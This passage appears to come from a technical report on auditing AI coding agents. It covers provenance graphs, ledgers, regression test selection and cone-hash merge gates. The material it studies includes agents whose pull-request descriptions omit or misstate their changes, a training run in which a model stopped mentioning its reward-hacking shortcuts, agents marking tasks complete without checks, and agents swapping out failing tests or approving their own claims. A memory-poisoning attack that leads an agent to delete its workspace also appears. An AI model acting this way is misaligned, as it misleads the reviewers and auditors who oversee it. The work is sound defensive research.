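A description of what changed is the easier kind to test, because anyone can compare it with the diff. Gong and colleagues' figure of 1.7% clear mismatches comes from an automatic score that checks whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentions are among those that changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. On hand-labelled examples, about 74% of the pull requests the score flagged were real mismatches, and it detected 55% of the real mismatches. If both rates held for the full set, the true share would be about 2.4%, though this is only a rough correction because the examples were not a simple random sample.

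Some of the mismatches are fairly harmless. In 74% of GitHub Copilot's cases, the description mentioned changes that the code did not contain. Projects merged only 3.4% of Copilot's 234 flagged pull requests. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of these descriptions may be plans that the agent never carried out. In those cases, a reviewer who opens the diff will see that it is empty.

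Descriptions that leave something out are more dangerous. They made up 22.0% of the mismatches that Gong and colleagues sorted by hand, and were the most common kind for Cursor and Devin. The `core` change is an example if its description mentions a faster report but not that a function used for logins now ignores time zones. The automatic score would probably miss the omission, because the length, file types and wording would all look normal. The similarity scores in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* wouldn't reliably reveal one missing sentence either.

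Review removes many of the bad descriptions, but not all. Projects merged 115 (28.3%) of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. Those 115 descriptions are now part of a project's history, where a later auditor may take them as an account of what happened.

### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

The reasons behind a change are harder to verify, because a diff doesn't record them. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a log can store that text. It often includes things that the final description omits, so auditors would like to rely on it.

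Whether they can depends partly on how the developer trained the model. During training, a program often grades the model's attempts, and the model can sometimes get a good grade by taking a shortcut, such as writing code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces the key figures. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

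Over the same period, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there would have been roughly 126 at the end. Shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to about 46, and those mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to about 80.

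Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty was why the model stopped mentioning them in the first run.

The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how often current coding agents leave out their real reasons. In both runs the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, and an auditor should use any such admission found in a log. But auditors usually can't find out whether a model's training included this kind of pressure, deliberately or by accident, so reasoning that mentions no shortcut is weak evidence that there was none.

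A graph can store the explanation without vouching for it. With made-up names for the session and for the colleague who approved the change, the record of 9b07 could contain these edges:

```
9b07       --WRITTEN_WITH--> model-7
9b07       --PRODUCED_IN---> session-77
9b07       --APPROVED_BY---> Tom
session-77 --STATED--------> c2: "nothing that uses this function needs time zones"
c2         --ABOUT---------> core
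```

An auditor can compare the first three edges with the records of the hosting platform and of the company that runs the model. The node *c2* is a claim, like the earlier *c1* about expired logins, and no test run supports it. A query for claims without evidence would return *c2*, and a test with an expired login from another time zone would prove it false.

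## Recording an agent's run as a provenance graph

The record of 9b07 shows `session-77` as a single node, but to check the agent's claim about time zones, an auditor needs to know what happened inside the session, such as whether the agent ever opened `auth`. Most coding agents already save a log of each session, and several research systems turn such logs into graphs, usually with the W3C PROV vocabulary or a similar one.

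### From log entries to nodes and edges

Suppose that, apart from the agent's own messages, the log of `session-77` has seven entries. Each entry becomes an activity, and the things it used or produced become entities:

| Log entry | Activity | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines asks for a faster report | `prompt-1` | | Her request |
| The agent reads a file | `read-2` | `report/monthly.py` | |
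| The agent reads a file | `read-3` | `core/timestamps.py`, old version | |
| The agent runs a profiler, which times each function | `run-4` | `report` and the modules it loads | Timings |
| The agent edits a file | `edit-5` | `core/timestamps.py`, old version | `core/timestamps.py`, new version |
| The agent runs the report's tests | `test-6` | `core/timestamps.py`, new version | Exit code 0 |
| The agent ticks off its to-do item | `todo-7` | | A claim that the task is done |

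Each version of a file has its own node, identified by its hash. If both versions of `core/timestamps.py` shared a node, the graph couldn't show which of them the tests ran on.

The log contains no read of any file in `auth`. If the log is complete, the agent did not look at the login code before claiming that nothing needs time zones. A missing read in a complete log is therefore useful evidence, unlike a missing edge in a call graph.

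The record is harder to complete when the agent runs commands. The log has the text of the profiler command and whatever the profiler printed, but the profiler may have opened hundreds of files that the agent's software has no record of. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a tool that also records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or start another program. The tool links these calls to the prompts and responses exchanged between the agent and its model.

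### How Soei keeps the record

*Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) describes a system designed for coding agents and tests a prototype on real sessions. The prototype reads the transcripts that GitHub Copilot's agent saves in the editor Visual Studio Code. It only observes the agent and never prompts it or blocks its actions.

When an agent asks to edit a file, the transcript records the request and the result as separate entries. Soei first marks the edit as proposed, then changes the status to acknowledged if the edit succeeds, rejected if it fails, or timed out if no result appears. Only acknowledged edits count as changes to the code. In the sessions studied, 40 of 3,548 edit requests (1.1%) never succeeded, and a tool that used only the requests would have shown all 40 as real changes.

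Before saving an event, Soei removes the text of prompts, messages, commands and output, and replaces file paths with hashes. It then adds the event to a ledger, a file that only ever grows. Each entry has a hash computed from the event and the previous entry's hash:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th event and ‖ means joining data end to end. If somebody alters event 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Khan and Kumar K S changed one acknowledgement in the middle of a real ledger, and the check detected it. However, someone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute every hash from event 500 onwards, so an auditor needs a copy of the latest hash stored where the agent can't change it. The chain also can't reveal an event that never reached the ledger.

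Soei builds its graph from the ledger. The node types are agents, sessions, activities, file versions, tasks, components, claims and proofs. Each inferred edge has a confidence score and a list of the events that support it.

Soei makes claims and proofs separate types because of its central rule that a task counts as verified only if some check ran after the last edit, passed, and used the files the task had changed. When an agent ticks off a to-do item, Soei records only a claim. A failed check makes the claim contested, and any later edit turns a verified task back into a claimed one.

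Under this rule, the task in `session-77` would count as verified because `test-6` ran after `edit-5`, used the new file and passed, but the logins would still be broken. Khan and Kumar K S state that "verified" means a check took place, not that the code is correct.

The prototype doesn't yet follow the full rule. It detects that a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test run counts as proof. It also identifies files by path instead of by content.

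### Forty-five sessions from one workstation

The study used every Copilot agent transcript on the first author's workstation from 23 April to 5 October 2026. The transcripts covered 45 sessions, with 102,233 log records and 20,577 tool executions. The sessions were all real work, including chip-validation scripts, web portals, editor extensions and data pipelines. Khan and Kumar K S divided them into 2,336 episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes.

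They wanted to know how often the agent handed back control without checking its last edit. A set of rules decided which actions counted as a check, such as compiling the code, running tests, running the changed program or opening the changed page in a browser. To test the rules, the first author drew random samples of 30 episodes and read what the agent had done after its last code edit. The errors led to three rounds of revision:

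| Version of the rules | Episodes labelled unverified | "Unverified" labels that the audit confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.1% | 20 of 30 |
| 2 | 27.4% | No audit |
| 3 | 27.4% | 22 of 30 |
| 4 | 25.1% | 25 of 30 |

The first version missed many checks because they didn't look like tests. For example, the agent often ran a one-line command to see whether a module would still load. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of the checks that version 4 found. Running the changed program made up 40.3%, and viewing the result in a browser made up 20.5%.

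An audit of 30 episodes that version 4 had labelled verified confirmed 29. Khan and Kumar K S used both error rates to correct the estimate:

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234

The first product is the share of episodes that the rules correctly labelled unverified. The second is the share that they labelled verified although no real check took place. After correction, an estimated 23.4% of code-editing episodes ended unverified (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%).

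The interval reflects the small audit samples, but not the reliance on sessions from one developer using one product. The study calls the audits blind, but each sample contained episodes with only one label, and the person checking them had helped write the rules. An audit by a second person who saw a mixture of labels would have been more convincing. The rules also can't detect tests that the developer ran outside the agent, so the developer may have checked some of the "unverified" code.

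The agent edited files for 322 to-do items and then marked them as completed. For 186 of them (57.8%), it ran no check in between. Khan and Kumar K S didn't correct this figure for the rules' errors. It is probably also inflated because an agent can mark several items as completed and then test them together, and those later checks aren't counted. Even so, a user watching the list would have seen these 186 items marked as completed before any check had confirmed them.

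The same data allowed a test of two rules for linking sessions. If a fault in one session came from a file that an earlier session wrote, an auditor has to find the earlier session. A timing rule links two sessions if the second starts within ten minutes of the first one ending. Soei links them if the second reads a file that the first was the last to write, which gave 24 pairs. The timing rule found only six of these, and it also linked one pair that shared no file. The median time between the write and the read was 8.8 days, so a somewhat longer window wouldn't have helped much.

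The 24 pairs are not an independent standard, though. Because the prototype matches paths, it can't detect whether something else overwrote the file in between. A session may also read a file without using anything in it.

The ledger took little storage or computing time. It reduced 76.1 MB of transcripts to 15.2 MB, and a laptop checked the whole chain in 0.34 seconds. Keeping the full history also matters because some monitoring tools load only a day of history or the first two megabytes of a transcript. Of the 45 sessions, 19 lasted more than 24 hours, and the six transcripts larger than two megabytes held 48.1% of all the data.

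### Secrets in the logs

Raw transcripts are risky to keep because they can contain credentials. Khan and Kumar K S searched theirs for text that looked like a password, key or access token, and found matches in 1,326 records from 16 of the 45 sessions. Some of these are probably harmless, since the search also matched ordinary-looking password settings. But 208 matches, covering five different tokens, had the exact format of a real access token.

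People typed only 44 of the 1,326 records. The other records were 654 messages from the agent and 628 inputs to its tools, so the agent was repeating secrets it had come across and passing them to commands. A company that stores transcripts for audit, or shows them on a dashboard, may be exposing its credentials to everyone who can view the transcripts.

The ledger contained no such matches because it stores no text. But without the text, an auditor can't tell what Ines asked for, which is one of the four questions about a change. The ledger would show that somebody sent a prompt before `edit-5`, but not what the prompt said. A company could keep the transcripts in a restricted archive and put only their hashes in the ledger, but it would still have to protect the archive and replace any credentials that leaked.

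### Other ways to build the graph

Soei depends on existing transcripts. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the developer to add a marker to each tool's code and route model calls through a wrapper. The wrapper records the prompt, the response, and the model's name and settings, and the software links each tool execution to the model calls behind it. Souza and colleagues demonstrate it on a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which a model chooses the control settings for each layer. Each choice influences the next, so someone investigating a bad layer may have to trace many earlier decisions.

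*AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds edges from raw logs after a run, without changing the agent. It first adds an edge wherever a call mentions an identifier from an earlier result, such as a file name or web address. It then lists weaker candidates, such as two steps that share a value, and asks a language model to propose corrections. It rejects any correction that would make a step depend on a later one. The finished graph distinguishes exact matches, candidates and the model's corrections.

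TraceCoder, by Alssadi, Syed and colleagues (2026), is a coding agent that keeps its history in an ordinary database. When it repairs code after a failed test, the agent adds a row for each snippet it changes, with the test, the failure message and the model's explanation. An auditor can then look up which failure led to a given line. But the agent adds a row even for a snippet it only reformatted. A model also wrote the tests, and some of them expected the wrong answer.

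*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the bill of materials to agents. One layer of its Agent-BOM lists what the agent has available, including its model, prompts, tools and long-term memory. The other records a run's goals, context, reasoning, decisions and actions. In one staged attack, an agent stored a command in its long-term memory because the attacker had disguised it as a maintenance rule. In a later session, the agent retrieved the command and deleted its own workspace. The graph contained a path from the deletion back to the attacker's message, a path that a log of the later session alone would have lacked.

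| System | What it records | Where the edges come from | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soei | Tool executions, edits, claims and checks, without their text | Matching requests to results, order of events and file paths | 45 sessions from one workstation |
| PROV-AGENT | Prompts, responses, model settings, tool inputs and outputs | Code added to the tools and around the model | Demonstration on one 3D-printing project |
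| AgentTrails | Tool calls and the items they use or produce | Shared identifiers, then similar values, then a model's corrections | Examples; 234 hand-labelled edges in 10 logs, with the full evaluation unfinished |
| TraceCoder | Changed snippets, failed tests and explanations | The agent's own repair loop | 30 single-file Python tasks; on average 30% of snippets had a history |
| Agent-BOM | Components, plus goals, reasoning, decisions and actions | Configuration files, logs and code added to the agent's software | Four staged attacks |

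None of these tests measured how many edges in a coding agent's graph were correct. Wu and colleagues came closest to doing so, since they have hand-labelled edges to compare with. Li and colleagues tested only attacks, so their results don't show how often Agent-BOM's rules would flag an ordinary run. Agent-BOM also has the most ambitious edges, which lead from context through reasoning to a decision. These edges depend partly on the model's written reasoning, which can leave out the real reasons for the decision.

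### Dependency explosion

Security researchers met a similar problem when tracing attacks on computers. An operating system can log which process (running program) read or wrote which file or network connection. But the log usually doesn't show which input led to which output, so a cautious analysis links every output of a process to everything the process had already read. In a long-running program, nearly all these links are false. Researchers call this dependency (or dependence) explosion.

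*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu) describes a user who visited 11 websites and received 14 emails in 29 minutes. One email contained a malicious link. The user clicked it, and Firefox downloaded a program that gave attackers access to the computer. An administrator who later traced the program back to Firefox found 225 network connections that could have delivered it. The whole provenance graph had 354 edges.

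Timing didn't identify the right connection. Firefox saves files in the background, and 21 harmless connections were active between the visit to the malicious page and the moment the file appeared. The closest in time was a connection to Google.

A language model has the same problem in a stronger form, because anything in its context can in principle influence what it does next. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) defines an agent's context at each step as all the earlier inputs, outputs and reasoning. In `session-77`, `todo-7` could depend on six earlier entries, `test-6` on five, and so on down to `read-2`, which could depend only on Ines's prompt. That makes 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 possible edges, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* entries.

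The sessions in Khan and Kumar K S's study averaged 457 tool executions, which would give about 104,000 possible edges between pairs of executions. Agents often shorten a long context by replacing its older parts with a summary, but the summary depends on everything it replaced. People who investigate security alerts want far smaller graphs. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) cites a survey of technical managers, who put the ideal at around 10 to 100 edges.

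*Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey of the field, concludes that only finer-grained recording can solve the problem, and that better analysis of coarse logs only reduces it. The finest step in an ordinary agent log is one call to the model, which includes the entire context.

### Splitting the run into units

Lee and colleagues looked at 94 long-running programs and found that all are built around loops that handle one event at a time, such as a page request or an incoming email. Their tool, BEEP, treats each pass through the loop as a separate unit and logs when one unit leaves data in memory for another. In the Firefox case, this cut the graph from 354 edges to 23 and identified the malicious email.

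An agent's run seems to divide naturally into episodes. The average session in the Soei study had about 52 episodes of nine tool executions each. If each execution could depend only on earlier ones in the same episode, there would be 52 × 36 = 1,872 possible edges, less than 2% of the number without this restriction.

But two web pages in a browser are usually unrelated, whereas an agent's episodes usually build on one another. If Ines had mentioned in an earlier episode that the company operates in a single time zone, her remark would still be in the context when the agent edited `core`. Splitting the session into episodes would remove the edge between her remark and the edit, which is the one an auditor would be looking for. BEEP can log data that passes between units, but a model doesn't fetch an old remark in a separate step that could be logged.

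A split is safe where the software actually starts a new context, as when an agent delegates work to a sub-agent that receives only a short task description. The sub-agent's actions can then depend only on that description, what it reads for itself and what the model learned in training.

### Matching content

Another approach is to look for reused text. In *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), the software tracks which command last wrote each line of a file. When a later command reads the file, it gets an edge from every command that wrote a line still in the file. A command that only overwrites the file gets no edges. The software also adds an edge when a command's text reuses something an earlier command printed.

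These edges are easy to check, but a step can depend on an earlier one without copying much from it. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) describes an agent that created a Telegram channel and printed the response, a list of updates, one of which contained the new channel's identifier. The agent then wrote code to extract the identifier from such a list. That code depends mainly on the response's structure, so a search for reused text might find only a few field names or nothing.

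The time-zone error is hard to catch this way. The agent may have dropped time zones because `report/monthly.py` uses only dates, but an omission leaves no text to match.

### Tracking information flow

Security systems for agents often label data by its origin and track the labels. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), a model's response receives the labels of every message in its input. This captures every influence that passes through the context, but it is another form of the 21-edge graph. The paper also mentions narrowing the labels by estimating which messages mattered and regenerating the response from those alone. The discarded messages can then influence the new response only by affecting which messages were kept.

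Cai and colleagues try to identify the influence afterwards with a tool called NeuroTaint. It checks whether material from an untrusted source, such as a web page, reached a sensitive action, such as sending an email. It looks first for copied text and then for similar meaning. If it finds neither, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have taken the action if the source's content had been neutral.

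In 400 test scenarios, 200 of which had a real flow of information, NeuroTaint detected 187 of the flows and raised 16 false alarms. A version of the labelling approach detected 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms. NeuroTaint detected 37 of the 40 flows in which the source changed the agent's decision without leaving recognisable content.

These results are good, but they cover a narrower question than a code auditor would ask. Cai and colleagues designed the scenarios themselves and knew in advance which source might matter. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. For the hardest cases, the evidence is one model's estimate of what another would have done. Rerunning the agent would give better evidence, but sessions rarely repeat exactly, so separating the source's influence from chance would take many runs with and without it.

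Most of the false alarms came from output that shared a topic with the source or that the model could have produced from general knowledge. Coding agents often produce such output. A model's training data contains thousands of timestamp functions, so an edit may resemble a file in the repository without being derived from it.

### What the log can settle

Research on provenance therefore predicts that a complete log will let an auditor reconstruct what an agent read, changed and ran, and in what order. It also predicts that any edge from something in the model's context to the model's next action will remain an inference. The Soei study supports the first prediction on a small scale, and the work on matching and information flow supports the second. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software for running agents and takes the same position. The software's links record only explicit relations between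 logged events, and the paper makes no claim about what caused a model's decision.

A graph can still contain inferred edges if it gives them their own type and records where they came from. For `edit-5`, it might contain:

```
edit-5 --USED-----------> core/timestamps.py (old version)
edit-5 --INFLUENCED_BY--> report/monthly.py
         {method: 'model judgement', confidence: 0.8}
```

To find out what the agent did to `core`, an auditor would follow only the `USED` edge. The `INFLUENCED_BY` edge suggests where to look for the reason, in this case a file that handles dates without times.

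## Tying test results to the code they cover

Suppose the login tests all passed last week in *t1*, the run at commit 4e1d. Commit 9b07 then changed `core`, which made *t1* stale even though nobody has edited `auth` since the run. The record of *t1* is still accurate, but it no longer supports any claim about how logins work today.

Signing the record wouldn't help. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, tested a system of signed messages between agents with 712 false claims. The only false claims the system accepted relied on real events that later changes had undone.

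Rerunning every test after every change is slow on a large project, and most of the effort is wasted. Software engineers have worked for decades on deciding which earlier results they can keep.

### How build systems decide what to rerun

A build system turns source files into a finished program in steps, which can include running the tests. To save time, it repeats a step only if something the step needs has changed. *Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2020) calls a build system minimal if it runs each step at most once per build, and only when the step depends, directly or indirectly, on an input that has changed. Repeating too few steps is worse than repeating too many, because the results can be wrong. *Forward Build Systems, Formally* (2022) points out that this can happen when a developer forgets to declare a dependency.

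Make, a build system more than 40 years old, repeats a step if any file the step depends on is newer than the step's output. Many later systems instead store a hash of every dependency with the result, a record that Mokhov and colleagues call a verifying trace. If all the hashes still match, the system keeps the result.

The two methods differ when a file's contents change but its recorded time doesn't. In *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) compared them in 24 made-up scenarios. Each involved a four-step research workflow in which one step was an approval under a written policy. Comparing contents gave correct and currently justified results in all 24. Make did so in 18, and in only 14 when the policy was missing from its list of dependencies. In four of Make's six failures with the full list, every value was right but at least one was no longer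 justified. Liu and colleagues chose scenarios to expose these weaknesses, so the counts don't show how often such failures occur in practice.

Some build systems can also stop a rebuild early, which is called early cutoff. If somebody adds a comment to a source file, the system has to compile that file again, but the compiled output may be identical to the old one. The system can then skip the later steps that depend on that output. To do this, it has to compare intermediate results, not just the original source files.

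Hashes also cover only what somebody thought to include. Bazel, a widely used build system, identifies each step by its declared inputs, its command and its environment variables. According to its documentation, Bazel doesn't track tools outside the project's workspace, so two developers with different compilers can wrongly share a result.

### Choosing which tests to rerun

Regression test selection applies the same idea to tests. *Efficient Incremental Code Coverage Analysis for Regression Test Suites* (2024) describes the usual inputs as the old and new versions of the code, the tests, and a dependency graph of the old version. The output is the set of tests whose behaviour may have changed, along with an updated graph for the next run. A selection is safe if it includes every affected test. In *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, Rothermel and Harrold compared the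 control-flow graphs of the two versions to find tests that run changed code, and proved that their method is safe under certain conditions.

How much a safe method saves depends on how detailed the graph is. In *File-Level vs. Module-Level Regression Test Selection for .NET*, Vasic, Parvez and colleagues (2017) studied a Microsoft project whose build system already skipped tests if the modules they needed hadn't changed. Tracking individual files instead of whole modules cut the remaining testing time by 65%.

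In Python, even file-level tracking is too coarse, because importing a module also runs the `__init__.py` file of every package above it, and those files often load much of the project. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2026) compared three tools on 500 commits from ten Python projects in *Names Are All You Need*. On average, a commit actually affected about 19% of the test files.

| Tool | Dependencies it follows | Test files skipped | Commits with no affected test missed |
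|---|---|---|---|
| EkstaP | File imports, including implicit ones | 7.4% | 100% |
| BabelRTS | File imports, without implicit ones | 28.4% | 76.6% |
| NameRTS | Names of functions, classes and variables | 69.9% | 99.6% |

NameRTS assumes that a name in the code could refer to anything in the project with that name. This gives far too many edges, so it removes some using context and records of earlier test runs. It missed affected tests in only two commits, one of them because an outside library called a function in the project and NameRTS doesn't analyse outside libraries.

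### From build steps to claims

*Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) applies these methods to coding agents' claims. For each claim, its tool stores who made it, the modules it concerns, the command that ran, the exit code, a hash of the output and, if the tool can determine it, the number of tests. It keeps failed runs too. It also stores a hash of the code, and what that hash covers determines when the claim becomes stale.

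The simplest choice is a hash of the module alone. In Assay a module is a directory, and its hash is

*h*(*m*) = H(sorted list of (path, H(contents)) for every file in *m*)

where H is a cryptographic hash function. Editing, adding, deleting or renaming any file in the directory changes *h*(*m*).

The cone hash, written *ĥ*(*m*), also covers everything the module depends on. It combines the module's own hash with the cone hashes of its direct dependencies. For the five-module application, with ‖ again meaning that the data is joined end to end:

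```
ĥ(core)   = H(core, h(core))
ĥ(util)   = H(util, h(util))
ĥ(auth)   = H(auth, h(auth) ‖ ĥ(core))
ĥ(report) = H(report, h(report) ‖ ĥ(core))
ĥ(app)    = H(app, h(app) ‖ ĥ(auth), ĥ(util))
```

Assay starts with `core` and `util`, which depend on nothing, and works upwards. This order would break down if `core` also loaded something from `auth`, because each cone hash would then need the other one first. Assay therefore puts modules that depend on each other, directly or through others, into one group. It computes a single hash for each group *C*:

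*ĥ*(*C*) = H(sorted list of (*m*, *h*(*m*)) for every *m* in *C* ‖ sorted list of *ĥ*(*C*′) for every group *C*′ that *C* depends on directly)

A module outside any cycle forms its own group. Dependencies between groups can't form a cycle, because Assay would have merged those groups, so there is always an order in which to compute the hashes. `auth` and `core` would share one cone hash, and an edit to either would change it, which is correct because each would be in the other's dependency cone.

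### Why the cone hash is enough

A claim is stale if the current cone hash of its module differs from the hash stored with the claim. Tiwari and colleagues prove that the two hashes differ exactly when something in the cone has changed. The proof assumes that the graph contains every dependency and that no two different inputs have the same hash.

First, suppose that a module in the cone has changed. Its module hash and cone hash then change too. The cone hashes of the modules that directly depend on it are computed from its cone hash, so they also change, and so on up to the module that the claim is about.

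If nothing in the cone has changed, every module in it still has the same dependencies, because the import statements are part of the files. Assay therefore computes the hash from the same inputs and gets the same result.

The modules whose claims become stale are therefore exactly those in the affected set. An agent can use this set before an edit to see which modules the change would affect, and an auditor can use it afterwards to see which results to redo.

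"Changed" here means that the files' bytes differ, so adding a comment to `core` would make the login tests stale even though the program behaves as before. Tiwari and colleagues compare a claim to a verifying trace, but the cone hash depends only on source files, so Assay cannot use early cutoff. Assay is minimal in Mokhov and colleagues' sense, but it can still require more reruns than some build systems would.

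### One edit to `core`

Suppose that each of the five modules has one claim, that its tests pass, and that the agent then edits `core`. The claims that become stale depend on which hash Assay stored with them:

| Claim about | Hash of the whole repository | Cone hash | Hash of the module alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| `core` | Stale | Stale | Stale |
| `auth` | Stale | Stale | Current (missed) |
| `report` | Stale | Stale | Current (missed) |
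| `app` | Stale | Stale | Current (missed) |
| `util` | Stale | Current | Current |
| Checks to rerun | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Using the hash of the whole repository, the auditor reruns the tests for `util`, which can't have been affected. If the auditor uses only the module's hash, they rerun one check and miss three necessary ones, including the login tests.

Tiwari and colleagues ran the same comparison on five public repositories. They gave every module one claim, then treated four randomly chosen modules as edited, and repeated this 100 times. Hashing the whole repository always meant rerunning everything.

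| Repository | Modules | Rerun with the cone hash | Rerun with the module hash | Required reruns that the module hash missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 195 | 7.9% | 2.1% | 22.7% |
| Express | 35 | 16.6% | 11.4% | 27.8% |
| Axum | 90 | 66.3% | 4.4% | 67.6% |
| Flask | 16 | 66.7% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Gin | 7 | 81.9% | 57.1% | 29.3% |

The savings depend mostly on how the repository's modules depend on each other. Most of FastAPI's modules are documentation examples that nothing else depends on, so a random edit usually affects very little. In Axum, almost everything depends on a few modules. Gin has only seven modules, and four edits directly change more than half of them.

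The last column probably understates the share of required reruns that the module hash misses. For FastAPI, the cone hash led to reruns of 7.9% of claims and the module hash to 2.1%, so the module hash missed about 73% of the required reruns across all trials. The same calculation for Axum gives 93%. The 22.7% figure for FastAPI appears to be an average of each trial's share. Most trials had few or no misses, but an edit to the main `fastapi` package affects 177 of the 195 modules and causes a huge number of misses.

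There are two reasons for caution. Real edits aren't random, and an agent may work mainly on the modules that everything else depends on. Assay's own graph also determined which reruns counted as required, so the cone hash couldn't miss any, even if the graph lacked some dependencies.

### The merge gate

Assay also includes a merge gate, a program that decides whether a change may join the shared copy of the code. It doesn't use a language model. It first sets a level of required evidence, based on the size of the affected set and the highest risk score in it. The score of a module is

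*r*(*m*) = ½ · min(1, commits in the last 90 days / 20) + ½ · min(1, modules that depend on it directly / 10)

If `core` had ten commits in that period, its score would be 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. Level 0 requires passing tests only for the changed modules, and Level 1 requires them for the whole affected set. Level 2 adds a code style check, a scan for passwords and keys, and a more critical review. Level 3 also requires a person's approval. Projects can set their own thresholds.

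The gate then looks for a suitable claim for each requirement. The claim must be current, its command must have finished without an error, and a reviewer other than whoever made the claim must have accepted it. Every entry in the record also needs a valid signature. For tests, the command must look like a real test runner and must have produced some output. The number of tests can't be lower than in earlier evidence for the same code unless a person has approved the change. This last rule should stop an agent from deleting a failing test.

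At Level 1 or above, the gate would block the `core` change until somebody reran the tests for `core`, `auth`, `report` and `app`. It would not accept *t1*, because the cone hash of `auth` has changed since that run.

Tiwari and colleagues tested the gate in twelve scenarios on a small Python project, with scripts playing the agent and the reviewer. The gate allowed the change in the three scenarios where the agent behaved honestly, though in one of them only after a person had settled a dispute. It blocked the change in the other nine, which included missing and outdated evidence, forged entries and an agent approving its own claim. In one of these, the agent broke the code, substituted a placeholder for the test that would have caught the error, and ran the tests, which passed. A careless reviewer accepted the result, but the gate still blocked the change because fewer tests had run than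 before.

The people who designed the checks also designed these scenarios, so it isn't surprising that the gate passed them all. An outside team trying to get around the gate would be a much better test.

### When a claim wrongly stays current

Build systems and test selection suggest that an auditor of coding agents can use a graph to detect out-of-date evidence mechanically, as long as the graph includes everything the evidence depended on. The auditor would need another way to tell whether the evidence was sufficient in the first place.

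The condition in the first part is hard to meet. Assay has a proper parser for Python but uses regular expressions to find imports in the other languages it supports. Tiwari and colleagues call this the largest source of missed dependencies and recommend that every graph come with a measured recall, but they don't give one for their own. BabelRTS is a rough comparison because it also relies on imports visible in the files. It missed at least one affected test in almost a quarter of commits, and in just over half of commits to pylint, which loads plugins as it runs. If Assay missed the dynamic import in `auth`, the gate wouldn't require new login tests after the edit to `core`.

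Imports don't capture every dependency. Upgrading an outside library or Python can change how `auth` behaves without changing any file in its cone. Tiwari and colleagues mention adding dependency versions to the hash as a future extension. Approvals have the same problem. If the company started requiring two approvals for changes that affect logins, Tom's approval of 9b07 would no longer be enough, but every cone hash would stay the same. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the approval policy as an input like any other.

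The tests can also fall outside the cone, because many projects keep them in a separate folder that `auth` doesn't depend on. Adding a stricter login test then leaves the cone hash of `auth` unchanged. An old claim that the tests for `auth` pass would remain current even if the new test fails, unless the claim also listed the test folder as one of its modules.

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, avoid this by storing a hash of the test suite next to the hash of the code. They also tested real language models, which Tiwari and colleagues did not. They asked a model to revise each of 27 small, correct programs five times under each of several conditions, and the model could leave the program unchanged. With a report from the current code, the model broke the program in 4 of 135 attempts. With an old report from a faulty version, it did so in 34. For one program, a smaller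 model reintroduced the exact error described in the old report in all five attempts.

Outdated evidence can therefore mislead an agent as well as an auditor, and comparing hashes before the agent sees a report would have prevented all 34 cases. But the old reports weren't the only cause, since the model also broke 17 programs when it received neutral text of the same length. The difference between 17 and 34 wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models were small and dated from 2024. In a larger experiment on 24 real bugs, checking hashes had no clear effect, partly because the agents rarely finished the task.

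### When a current claim isn't enough

Now suppose the graph is complete and the gate requires all four sets of tests. The agent reruns them at commit 9b07. If the login tests include an expired login from another time zone, they fail and the gate blocks the change. Without such a test, all four sets pass, the reviewer accepts them and the gate lets the fault through, even though every claim is current, signed and true.

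The rule about the number of tests doesn't solve this, because an agent could replace each failing test with a trivial one and keep the total the same. Tiwari and colleagues suggest tracking individual tests, which would catch some of these replacements, but an agent could still weaken a test without changing its name. They acknowledge that the gate checks whether evidence is plausible, not whether it is sufficient. They also warn that two models from the same company may overlook the same fault, and that an agent that can read the signing key can forge the whole record.

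A stricter audit history has similar limits. *ESAA-Security* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) proposes a system for security audits of AI-written code in which agents can change the state of an audit only by submitting structured proposals, for instance to take on a task or to report a finding with its evidence. A program checks each proposal against fixed rules and adds the accepted ones to an append-only log. An agent must also state the status it assumes its task has, so the program can reject work based on an outdated view of the audit.

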